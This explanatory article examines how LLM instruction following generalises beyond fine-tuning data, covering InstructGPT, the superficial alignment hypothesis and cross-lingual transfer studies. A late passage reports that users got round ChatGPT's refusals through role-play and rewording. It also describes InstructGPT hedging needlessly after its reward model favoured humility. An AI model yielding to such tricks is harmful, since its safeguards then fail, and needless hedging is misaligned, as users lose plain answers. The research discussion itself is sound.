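# How instruction following generalises beyond the fine-tuning data in large language models

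## Instruction tuning and what lies outside its data

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train an assistant in two stages. They first pretrain the network to predict the next token across a vast collection of web pages, books and code, then fine-tune it on much less data to do what users ask. In the early and best documented systems, nearly all the fine-tuning data was in English and most of it was prose. The finished models still carry out many requests in other languages, about computer programs, and of other kinds that the fine-tuning data barely covered. Researchers call this generalisation beyond the fine-tuning data, and they disagree about what the models have learned when it happens.

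### Why a base model continues the text

A base model has gone through pretraining and nothing else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that is prompted with "What is the capital of France?" and might continue with "What is the capital of Germany? What is the capital of Italy?" This is a good output by the standard of its training, because quizzes and worksheets are full of questions in a row, which makes another question a likely next line. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described the company's base model GPT-3 similarly in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying it was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage".

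The list of questions is weak evidence about whether the model has learned the fact. The same model would very probably complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". After a bare question, though, the answer is only one of many ways a web page might continue.

### From demonstrations to reinforcement learning

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step recipe that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Most later training recipes derive from it.

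It begins with demonstrations. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good responses to roughly 13,000 prompts, some of which OpenAI's customers had submitted and some of which the contractors had made up. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these pairs. This is instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning. For $k$ pairs, each an instruction $x_i$ with its response $y_i$, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, give a loss for training to minimise, which amounts to

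$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_{\theta}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the instruction and on the response so far. The loss therefore falls as the model gives more probability to what the contractor wrote.

Instruction tuning still trains the model to predict text with the pretraining loss, but on pairs of instructions and responses, and with two practical changes. Developers now usually wrap each pair in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the response begins. They also compute the loss only on the response, so the model isn't trained to predict instructions. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position* that only successful responses follow the marker that opens the assistant's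 turn in the training data, so a successful response becomes the likely continuation.

Next comes a reward model, which scores how good a response is to a given instruction. For InstructGPT the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the rankings. It takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a number $r(x,y)$. For each pair in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, training reduces

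$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the gap between the two scores into a probability that people prefer the first response. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of two gives about 88%.

Finally, the instruction-tuned model generates responses to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Training also applies a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities drift from those of the instruction-tuned model, because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a high score on text unlike anything people ranked may mean very little. Training against a reward model fitted to human preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Unlike instruction tuning, it works on whole responses and also pushes the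 model away from bad ones.

Training recipes have grown since then. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert describes Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024 with about a million instruction examples, most of them written by other models, and about a million preference pairs. It ends with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking whether a response meets some condition, such as giving the correct answer to a sum. The data covers mathematics and coding as well as general requests. Requests about code were at the edge of InstructGPT's training data but are well within a newer model's, so anyone describing what a model does "outside" its data needs to specify which data.

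### Two distributions

The fine-tuning distribution is the range of instructions and responses used in all training after pretraining. The pretraining distribution, the range of text the base model learned from, is far wider. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers, treats pretraining, fine-tuning and test data as separate distributions because test data can differ from one of the first two and match the other. Hewitt and colleagues give the standard example. When they fine-tune a model only on poems and then ask it for a recipe, the request is "out-of-distribution to the finetuning, but not to the pretraining".

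A request in French is the same kind of case. More than 96% of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data was in English, but its base model had learned from a broad sample of the internet. Even corpora filtered for English contain other languages. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran a language classifier over six nominally English corpora and estimated that each held between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. They also tested how models pretrained on such text performed in dozens of languages. One of the models, RoBERTa, did better in languages that had more text in its pretraining data, with rank correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 across the tests. The tests involved predicting missing words and labelling parts of speech, and none of the models had been trained to follow instructions.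 The results therefore show that an "English" model can have learned some French, but not whether instruction following learned in English carries over to French.

In this field, "outside the fine-tuning distribution" means rare in or absent from the fine-tuning data, though often common in the pretraining text. Models therefore seldom have to generalise to something wholly new. For example, the combination of a French request, chat markers and a response that does as asked may be rare in the training data, even if each part is common on its own.

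Developers often keep their pretraining data private, so outsiders cannot check what a model has already seen. Pretraining data also increasingly contains instructions. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a pipeline that converts ordinary documents into instruction-answer pairs, about three per document, and yields some 300 billion tokens from a single corpus. A model pretrained on this data is hardly a base model in the older sense, even though it has had no fine-tuning. Hewitt and colleagues addressed this problem by testing OLMo-7B-Feb2024 alongside the stronger Llama-2-7B, because OLMo's developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining.

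### Ways to fall outside

Language is the easiest departure from the training data to define, since the same request can appear in English and in Thai with nothing else changed. A change of task is harder to define. Contractors who sorted customers' prompts for InstructGPT put 45.6% under open-ended generation, 12.4% under open question answering, 11.2% under brainstorming, 4.2% under summarisation and 1.9% under extracting information. There was no separate category for code. Researchers can control this departure by leaving a whole kind of task out of training and then testing on it (a held-out task), but they have to decide where one task ends and another begins. For example, summarising a program could count as a new task or as an old task applied to new material.

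The new material differs from the fine-tuning data in subject matter. Hupkes and colleagues call this a change of "domain", a term they concede has no precise definition. It covers differences in topic and style, such as those between biomedical papers and telephone calls.

The remaining group consists of output constraints, which are explicit demands on the form or content of a response, such as a word limit. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) notes that IFEval, a widely used benchmark, covers only 25 constraints that a program can check, which leaves out an unlimited number of others. Unlike French or biomedicine, which are plentiful in pretraining text, some constraints are probably rare everywhere, such as a requirement that every third sentence of a paragraph be a question. Odd constraints like this may be the closest these tests come to something entirely new to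 the model.

Real requests mix all of these. If a model fails when asked in French to summarise some code in exactly 40 words, it is hard to tell which part of the request caused the failure.

### Lacking an ability and not using it as told

A model may fail on an instruction because it lacks the ability to do what is asked, or because it has the ability but does not use it as told. Only the second is a failure of instruction following proper. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, illustrate the first with a model that handles Spanish instructions badly because its pretraining included little Spanish, not because of any change to the fine-tuning method.

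*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, offers a working test for when a model fails to do what the user wants. A model fails if it produces output B when the user would prefer A, and it is capable both of producing A and of telling when the user wants A. It counts as capable of a task if prompting, a small amount of fine-tuning or a similar technique can get it to do the task without adding the ability. The researchers gave Codex programming problems preceded by three solved examples, which were either correct or subtly wrong. Codex wrote buggier code after the wrong examples, although its results after the correct ones showed that it could do better. The gap between the two conditions was wider in larger models, and adding an instruction to write correct code regardless helped only a little.

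The researchers consider it unlikely that the flawed examples were instead so unusual that they threw the model off, because public code is full of such bugs. They also assumed, without testing it, that a little fine-tuning would let Codex recognise the instruction, which makes this part of their argument weaker.

Errors from base models need particularly careful interpretation. Chan and colleagues observe that good textbooks deliberately print wrong answers to explain the mistakes. A base model that picks a wrong option after "Answer:" may be reproducing that pattern, so its error is poor evidence that it can't answer correctly.

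Clymer and colleagues turn the distinction into a number, which they call elicitation:

$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{S}{T}$$

Here $S$ is the model's accuracy on a target set after tuning on different data, and $T$ is the accuracy it can reach on that set after tuning on suitable data. Suppose a model tuned on English scores 72% on Spanish, and tuning on Spanish would raise this to 80%. Elicitation is then 72/80, or 0.9, and the 20 points between 80% and 100% are a shortfall in the model's ability rather than in its generalisation.

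The ratio can be misleading because these models choose the better of two responses, so guessing alone gives 50%. In this example, that would already be an elicitation of about 0.63, so the researchers also report the gain over an untuned baseline. Tuning on the target might also teach a new skill and so inflate $T$. The researchers limited this risk by using at most 650 target examples.

### Three hypotheses

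**(a) Training brings out a general notion of following instructions.** Ouyang and colleagues proposed this when InstructGPT handled some requests in languages other than English and about code. If this is right, a tuned model should follow instructions in any language and on any task it has the ability for, even when they call for an unusual or unattractive response. Its failures should mostly come from missing abilities.

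**(b) Training only gets the model to answer, and the model learns how responses relate to instructions in pretraining.** OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives an early version of this view. It describes the training as unlocking abilities GPT-3 already had, since the training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. *LIMA* (2023) named a broader version the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that models learn nearly all their knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches them "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

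If hypothesis (b) is right, a base model should already give the right response to an instruction more probability than a good response to a different instruction, even if it would generate neither. Researchers can check this before any tuning. Very small or badly incomplete training sets should also be enough to produce instruction following. Instruction following should transfer poorly to areas that pretraining barely covered, such as a language that is rare in the pretraining data.

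In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) make the broad version of the hypothesis measurable. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The hypothesis is then that, for many hard tasks, this length becomes small once the program may use the pretrained weights. They do not specify how small counts as superficial. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the related view that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant.

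The broad version has many critics. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call it "at best, an over-simplification", because more fine-tuning examples keep improving performance on reasoning tasks. Lambert thinks that large-scale reinforcement learning has made it plainly wrong. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) concludes that a significant part of alignment is superficial, but not all of it. These objections mainly concern where abilities come from. A model could learn a lot of mathematics after pretraining and still have learned the link between instruction and response during pretraining, so the narrower claim in (b) might still hold.

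**(c) The model learns a feature that usually accompanies following instructions.** In almost every demonstration, the response that does as asked is also fluent, plausible and agreeable. These demonstrations therefore fit both "follow the instructions" and "imitate an agreeable human". Clymer and colleagues suspect that confusion between the two causes several known failures. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse if the reward model has learned the wrong feature, because it then trains the model directly towards that feature.

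Agreeable, plausible text exists in French and in discussions of code, so (c) also predicts good performance in other languages and on many new tasks. Success on ordinary French requests therefore doesn't distinguish (c) from (a). Their predictions differ only when the two features call for different responses, for instance when a user asks for a deliberately wrong answer or for an honest check of an opinion the user plainly holds.

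Hypotheses (a) and (b) can both hold, because (a) concerns what the tuned model has and (b) concerns where it came from. Pretraining may already have produced a general notion of following instructions, which a little tuning then puts to use. Hypothesis (b) is also compatible with (c), if tuning activates an agreeable character from the pretraining text. Hypotheses (a) and (c) do conflict, though each could be true of the same model on different instructions.

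## The first observation: InstructGPT in 2022

Hypothesis (a) began with a handful of responses that the largest InstructGPT model gave to requests in languages other than English and questions about code. Ouyang and colleagues published them next to GPT-3's responses to the same prompts and took them as a sign that their models were "able to generalize the notion of 'following instructions'".

### What the model trained on

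Contractors wrote most of the prompts for the demonstrations. Most of the prompts for the two later stages came from customers using the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models.

| Training stage | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

The figure of 11,295 overstates how varied the contractors' prompts were. Contractors often wrote one general instruction with several worked examples, which the researchers turned into many training items by including a different subset of the examples each time.

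Customers mostly asked for open-ended generation, question answering and brainstorming, but also for chat (8.4%), rewriting (6.6%), classification (3.5%), answers to questions about a supplied text (2.6%) and tasks that fit no category (3.5%).

The 96% figure for English comes from an automatic language classifier that the researchers ran on about 110,000 prompts, roughly the size of all three training sets and their validation sets combined. They suspected that the true share was 99% or higher, because the classifier made mistakes. That would mean 1,100 or fewer prompts were in other languages, rather than the roughly 4,400 implied by the classifier. They list 36 of these languages, including French, Swedish and Tibetan. Contractors usually skipped material they weren't qualified to judge, but some used a translation service to evaluate simple instructions in languages they didn't speak,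 so the model may have had a little direct feedback on its responses in other languages.

The researchers describe code, too, as a "tiny minority" of the data, without giving a percentage. One of the prompts they made up to illustrate what customers typically sent consists of some Java code and a question about which language it is in.

The claim that InstructGPT generalised to unfamiliar tasks concerned summarising code and answering questions about it. Ordinary summarisation, which made up 4.2% of customers' prompts, was in the training data, for instance as a news article followed by "Tl;dr:", so it does not count as an unfamiliar task.

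### A frog in French and in Swedish

The best known example is a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more writing prompts in French, one of them for a story about a child with an imaginary friend. This is the same tendency that makes a base model follow one quiz question with another, and GPT-3 showed it in English too. Axios reports Leike's example that GPT-3, asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might respond with similar requests about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang.

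InstructGPT wrote a story in French about a lost and exhausted frog who jumps into a time machine and arrives in an ancient city on a starry night. The plot is muddled, since she tours the Roman forum and reaches Greece only in the last lines, but the response includes everything the prompt required.

The French example comes close to changing only the language while keeping the task fixed, because the training had covered almost everything else in the request. The researchers' illustrative prompts include a request for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal, and their guidance to contractors used one for a story about a wise frog as its example of an explicit instruction.

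A Swedish version of the request, in the paper's appendix, went less well. GPT-3 again produced more writing prompts, in Swedish. InstructGPT wrote a complete story about a time-travelling frog in ancient Greece, but in English, leaving the Swedish word "groda" (frog) untranslated twice.

The French prompt ends with "en français", so writing in French was part of the instruction, whereas the Swedish prompt doesn't mention a language. InstructGPT may have written in French only because of those two words, though one sample for each prompt can't settle this. The French story is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the model would respond in the user's language without being told to.

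### Two questions about code

The main code example is a short Python function that computes a binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose $r$ things from $n$. The prompt contains the function and a question about the purpose of its list `C`.

The list holds one row of Pascal's triangle at a time. It starts as a 1 followed by $r$ zeros. On each of $n$ passes, the function works from right to left and adds to each entry the entry on its left. With $n=4$ and $r=2$ the list goes from [1, 0, 0] to [1, 1, 0], [1, 2, 1], [1, 3, 3] and finally [1, 4, 6]. The function returns the last entry, 6, which is the number of ways to choose two things from four.

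GPT-3 continued the question with four multiple-choice options, such as "to store the value of C[0]", and picked none of them. InstructGPT answered in prose that the list holds binomial coefficients while the code "iterates through the values of n and r". The researchers note that this answer "isn't quite correct". They don't specify the error, but $n$ and $r$ stay fixed while the row number and the position in the row change.

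They also report that GPT-3 answers this question in about half of its attempts. The published example therefore pairs one of GPT-3's failures with a near miss from InstructGPT, and the models differ in how reliably they answer. This fits OpenAI's description of the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. If GPT-3 can explain the list half the time, fine-tuning didn't need to teach it anything about Pascal's triangle, only to make an answer more likely than a quiz.

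A second code example is less favourable to InstructGPT. The task is to describe a function that finds prime numbers with a sieve, and the prompt ends with the word "Description:". GPT-3 first explained correctly that the code removes the multiples of each prime in turn, then made mistakes as it went through the code line by line. InstructGPT's account was tidier, but it never mentioned removing multiples, which is how a sieve works, and it wrongly stated that the list of primes initially contains 2. A reader would learn more about how the code works from GPT-3's first two sentences than from InstructGPT's answer. The closing "Description:" probably helped GPT-3, because a description usually follows that word on web pages.

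### How much the examples can support

Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate the behaviour, but did not choose among the outputs. Each output is therefore a fair sample of what the model did with that prompt, but the prompts themselves may be far from typical. If a model answered only one French request in five in French, a researcher could still find plenty of successful prompts.

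Ouyang et al. did not count how often the model succeeded, and their wording is imprecise. In the introduction, they write that InstructGPT "sometimes" follows instructions in other languages. In the results, they write that it "often" produces English when the instruction is in another language, but in the caption to the examples they write "sometimes". They are more confident about code, calling the model reliable at answering questions about it, though they again give no figure.

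Ouyang and colleagues did measure other kinds of generalisation. The test prompts came from customers who had no data in the training set, and contractors who had not helped produce the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. These tests involved new people, but the languages and types of task were much the same as in training.

The comparison with GPT-3 has its own problems. In the main evaluation, the researchers also tested GPT-3 with a prefix of worked examples, which two of them had competed for an hour to find. People preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but to GPT-3 with the prefix only 71% of the time. For the French and code samples, the researchers used GPT-3 without a prefix, and they acknowledge that it can do these tasks with more careful prompting. GPT-3 does badly at high temperatures, so they sampled it at a lower temperature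 than InstructGPT, which made it choose its most likely words more often. This smaller difference in the set-up favoured GPT-3.

Another complication is that the model behind the examples went on training on ordinary text throughout reinforcement learning. In the variant that the researchers call InstructGPT, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

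where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the instruction-tuned model it started from, and $z$ is a passage drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data. The first part is the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, less the penalty for drifting from the instruction-tuned model. The second part is plain next-token prediction. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining passages for every response the model generated, or about two million in all. Some of these passages must have been in French and some in code, given what GPT-3 had learned from.

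The researchers published no count of how often the models followed French instructions, but they did test translation from French into English, scored by overlap with human translations (BLEU, out of 100). Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 38.9 and the instruction-tuned model 36.9. Reinforcement learning lowered the score to 24.2 without the pretraining passages and to 34.3 with them. Part of the drop may come from formatting, since the researchers cut off each answer at the first line break. Even so, the model that wrote the frog story had a training step that helped preserve its French, and there is no published sample from the variant without that step.

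There are also no French or code samples from the instruction-tuned model, so the examples can't show whether the effect needed reinforcement learning. Customers' experience can't show this either, because OpenAI trained the versions it sold with the same human feedback but a slightly different method.

The samples show that a model tuned almost entirely on English prose can follow an instruction in French and give a roughly right answer about code. They are weak evidence of how often it does so, and the few non-English and code prompts in the data may have contributed to these abilities.

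### Where it failed

InstructGPT's most visible failure with prompts in other languages was replying in English. In episode 24 of the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2023), Leike recalled asking InstructGPT in German for a summary and getting one in English. He thought the model could recognise the language perfectly well, which would mean it had an ability it failed to use.

A likely cause is that almost every good response in the training data was in English. Training a model to do as the prompt asks will then also train it to write in English, because nothing in the data separates the two. This is a difficulty for hypothesis (a), under which failures should mostly come from missing abilities. A defender could reply that nobody had told the model to write in German or Swedish, so it broke a convention of conversation rather than an instruction. On that view, the model had learned to follow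 instructions in general, but had learned to reply in the prompt's language only for English, where doing so looks the same as always writing in English.

Another failure is that InstructGPT goes along with false premises. When the researchers asked it "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?", it replied that there was no clear answer, and then that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspect this happens because few training prompts contained false premises. But French prompts were also rare, and the model did much better on those, so rarity alone can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that a French request calls for the same sort of response as an English one, whereas a question with a false premise calls for a response that rejects the question.

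The answers the contractors rewarded may also have contributed. The contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when producing the training data, and the researchers reversed that order only for the final evaluations. The guidance for those evaluations covers this very case, stating that if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the response should refute the premise. A contractor working under the earlier priorities had less reason to prefer a refutation to an answer that went along with the question.

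The reply about socks also hedges, which InstructGPT did even with simple questions. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it responded that there was "no way to accurately predict" the result and listed the factors involved, then said that the pumpkin might break. The researchers had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging as a result. If so, this is a small instance of hypothesis (c), because the model learned something that often accompanies a good answer and produced it where it made the answer worse. The researchers believed that they could greatly reduce both the hedging and the acceptance of false premises by collecting training examples that target them.

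InstructGPT also did worse when an instruction combined several constraints, as in a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, or included one that is hard for language models, such as an exact number of sentences. Unlike false premises, explicit constraints were common in training, appearing in about a quarter of both the demonstration prompts and the reward-model prompts. InstructGPT followed them more often than GPT-3 on customers' prompts. The shortfall therefore looks more like a limit on what the model could do, or on what the training rewarded, than a gap in the data. Later benchmarks measure this shortfall directly.

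### Instructions to be offensive

Another experiment by Ouyang and colleagues bears on whether InstructGPT had merely learned to imitate an agreeable person. They gave the models 5,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for measuring offensive output, and used an automatic tool, the Perspective API, to score the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1. The models were given no instruction in one condition, told to be polite and respectful in another, and told to use "maximally biased and offensive language" in a third.

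With no instruction, the largest GPT-3 and the largest InstructGPT scored almost the same, 0.231 and 0.234. Telling the models to be offensive raised GPT-3's score to 0.285 and InstructGPT's to 0.400. Telling them to be respectful lowered InstructGPT's score to 0.196 but barely changed GPT-3's, which was 0.233. Both instructions thus shifted InstructGPT's score further in the intended direction. The instruction to be offensive barely changed the score of the smallest InstructGPT model, which has 1.3 billion weights.

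A model that had only learned to sound agreeable should not become more offensive than GPT-3 when told to, so the result favours (a) over (c) for this sort of request. It is also an average over thousands of prompts, so it is much firmer evidence than the frog story. However, it does not establish generalisation beyond the data. The contractors put helpfulness first even when a request was potentially harmful, and they marked 6.9% of the reward-model training prompts as containing sensitive content, so similar requests may well have been in the training set.

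### The comparison with FLAN and T0

Andresen (2022), in *OpenAI's InstructGPT*, reports a talk in which Long Ouyang, the paper's lead author, was asked whether the training method was responsible for the generalisation. Ouyang wasn't sure, but suspected that the generalisation "just comes from the diversity of different use cases" among OpenAI's customers. He also mentioned that the model could do some basic coding tasks although none of the contractors were programmers.

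If he was right, the later training stages must have produced most of the effect, because customers supplied only 11% of the demonstration prompts. They supplied 80% of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning.

A comparison with two earlier collections of training data, FLAN and T0, comes closest to testing this guess. Other researchers had built both by adding instructions to existing academic datasets. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. They kept the version of each model that their reward model scored highest, then had contractors compare responses to customers' prompts.

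The FLAN and T0 models beat plain GPT-3 and roughly matched GPT-3 with the prefix of worked examples. They lost to the model tuned on OpenAI's set of about 13,000 demonstrations, though they had trained on nearly 80 times as many examples. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

The researchers offer two reasons. Academic datasets concentrate on tasks that a program can score, mainly classification and question answering, but these tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up 57%. It is also hard to make such datasets as varied as what real users type. Both reasons are consistent with Ouyang's guess that variety matters more than quantity.

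However, the test favoured InstructGPT. Its prompts came from the same source as InstructGPT's training prompts, though from different customers, while the FLAN and T0 models had not been trained on anything similar. The comparison shows that a million academic examples prepare a model poorly for customers' requests, which is a limit on how far instruction tuning generalises. It doesn't show that InstructGPT would generalise better to tasks new to all the models. The researchers could have tested this by giving each model the same French requests and questions about code, but they report no such results.

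### Why the result mattered for alignment

Ouyang and colleagues did this work as part of a programme on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. They considered the generalisation important because it would be prohibitively expensive to have people supervise a model on every task. If training on some tasks makes a model follow instructions on others, developers can rely on it for more tasks than they can check. The researchers added that more work was needed to learn how well this generalisation would hold up as models became more capable.

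Cost is the milder version of the problem, since OpenAI could have hired French speakers to judge the frog story. Leike was more concerned with tasks that people can't judge reliably. He told AXRP that he had originally wanted to avoid depending on generalisation, because neural networks often behave badly outside their training distribution and nobody understood why. He wanted the tasks people checked to come from the same distribution as those they didn't. By 2023 his colleagues at OpenAI were studying whether a model supervised only on easy problems would also do well on hard ones. The InstructGPT examples are at best indirect evidence about that, since a story in French is no harder to write or check than one in English for someone who knows both languages.

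Leike also pointed out that other trained behaviour had generalised much less well. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT, InstructGPT's successor, to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a crime, but users soon found that they could get round the refusals by having the model play a role or by using other tricks of wording. Refusing did not carry over to a rephrased request in the same language, even though following instructions had carried over to new languages with hardly any examples. Some commentators thought the transfer to new languages needed no special explanation, because GPT-3 already knew them. Leike said he couldn't explain the contrast and doubted that anyone else could.

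## Controlled tests across human languages

InstructGPT's French story about a frog shows that a model tuned on English can follow an instruction in another language, but not how often or how well. To measure this, researchers tune a base model on English instructions alone, then give it the same requests in several languages. When training in one language improves a model's answers in another, they call it cross-lingual transfer. The better designs also include a model tuned on the test language for comparison, because a poor answer in Russian may be due to the base model's weak Russian rather than weak transfer.

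### Scoring the parts of a response separately

Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, scored fluency, factual accuracy and use of the right language separately, because a response can succeed on one and fail on another. They started from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, whose pretraining data was about 2% non-English, and tuned it on Dolly, a set of 15,000 English instructions and responses. They tested it in English, French, Portuguese and Russian on 25 kinds of task, such as writing an email or suggesting a recipe. Fluent speakers judged the responses to 30 instructions, and GPT-3.5 judged the responses to 113.

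The table gives the human judges' scores, from 0 to 2, for this model and for one tuned on the 1,000 English examples of LIMA. The columns for other languages show the average for French, Portuguese and Russian. Responses in the wrong language count only towards the "right language" score.

| Quality | 15,000 examples, English | 15,000 examples, other languages | 1,000 examples, English | 1,000 examples, other languages |
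|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.77 | 1.35 | 1.60 | 0.94 |
| Right language | 2.00 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 1.27 |
| Fluency | 2.00 | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.25 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.80 | 1.46 | 1.83 | 1.16 |

With 15,000 examples, the model usually answered in the right language and wrote it well, apart from some invented words in Russian. It was much less reliable on facts. It explained the rules of sports popular in the United States well in English but often made them up in other languages. So the model had the knowledge but couldn't reliably produce it in Russian.

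English-only tuning probably didn't cause the factual errors in the other three languages. When Chirkova and Nikoulina added machine translations of Dolly to the tuning data, the model replied in the right language more often (1.96), but its factual accuracy in those languages fell to 1.24. By the elicitation measure, this suggests a lack of ability rather than poor generalisation. However, the machine translations may have been poor training data, and 30 instructions per language is a small sample.

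Another part of the experiment gives more support to hypothesis (a), that tuning brings out a general notion of following instructions. The researchers added demands to the requests, such as answering briefly, using simple words or formatting the answer in a certain way. The model met 65% of these demands in Russian and 62% in English. The demands it failed to meet, such as capitalising the first letter of every word, were mostly the same in both languages. One exception was formatting the answer as a web page, which it managed 57% of the time in English and 14% in Russian.

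These results depended on the amount of data and on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A rate ten times lower than the best one left some responses irrelevant to the request, and a rate ten times higher made the model mix languages or answer in the wrong one. With LIMA's 1,000 examples, the model did nearly as well in English as before but much worse in other languages, at every learning rate the researchers tried. A cut-down version of Dolly gave similar results, so the cause was the size of the set and not something peculiar to LIMA.

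### Text in one language, instructions in another

An earlier experiment kept the language of the instruction apart from the language of the material. Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, worked mainly with BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights and pretraining data in 46 human languages. They tuned it in three ways:

- **BLOOMZ-P3** trained only on P3, the English collection behind the T0 model.
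- **BLOOMZ** trained on tasks in 46 languages, but with the instructions in English.
- **BLOOMZ-MT** trained on much the same tasks, with many of the instructions machine-translated to match.

The researchers tested all three models on types of multiple-choice task that they had left out of training. English-only tuning was enough to produce transfer. BLOOMZ-P3 beat untuned BLOOM by over 50% at choosing the right ending for a passage in various languages. BLOOMZ did better still, even on English tasks, but its training set also contained new tasks and new wordings, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra languages alone.

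BLOOMZ also did better than chance on XNLI in languages that neither training stage had deliberately included, such as Thai. In XNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers searched 1% of BLOOM's pretraining documents and found that 0.006% of the sentences were in Thai, which would come to about 20 million tokens in the whole collection.

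In that test, the two sentences were in the unfamiliar language but the instruction was in English. When the researchers machine-translated the instruction as well, BLOOMZ's average accuracy in these languages fell from 45.65% to 36.48%. Guessing gives about 33%, so the model lost roughly three quarters of its advantage over chance. On three other tests, accuracy fell by less than three points, but on two of these BLOOMZ had started only a few points above chance, which left little room for a larger fall.

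BLOOMZ's accuracy also fell in languages it had trained on, from 52.99% with English instructions to 37.56% with machine-translated ones and 40.4% with human translations, so unfamiliar languages don't fully explain the fall. Translation quality explains some of it, since the human translations worked better, but the main cause is more likely that BLOOMZ had trained only on English instructions. BLOOMZ-MT did about four points better on the human translations and about four points worse on English instructions. BLOOMZ could therefore often work with French or Thai text without being equally able to follow instructions in those languages, and many "multilingual" benchmarks test only the first, easier ability.

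### Replies in the wrong language

Like InstructGPT, BLOOMZ tended to answer in English when prompted in other languages. Muennighoff and colleagues give examples in which it judged film reviews as asked but replied in English, and they note that naming the desired language in the prompt works well as a fix. This fits the explanation suggested earlier for why InstructGPT wrote in French when told to, but in English when a Swedish prompt didn't specify a language.

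Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, looked for the smallest change in the data that would fix this. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 English conversations. They then replaced the English conversations 200 at a time, first with Spanish ones, then Russian, German, Chinese and French. GPT-3.5 graded the responses in 16 languages on a six-point scale, and any response in the wrong language got the lowest grade.

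Adding Spanish alone raised the scores substantially in most of the other languages. Adding Russian raised them further, but then they levelled off, and even adding the test language usually made no significant difference. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 still needed a second language, but its scores mostly levelled off after Spanish.

The 200 Spanish conversations could help in a language absent from the tuning data by showing the model that its replies should match the user's language. English-only data, like InstructGPT's, fits both the rule "reply in English" and the rule "reply in the user's language". Once the data includes some Spanish, only the second rule fits. Kew and colleagues similarly suggest that a little multilingual data teaches a simple mapping from input language to output language. Their other tests support this, since additional tuning languages brought no consistent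 gain on multiple-choice questions and XNLI, where the model doesn't have to write in any particular language.

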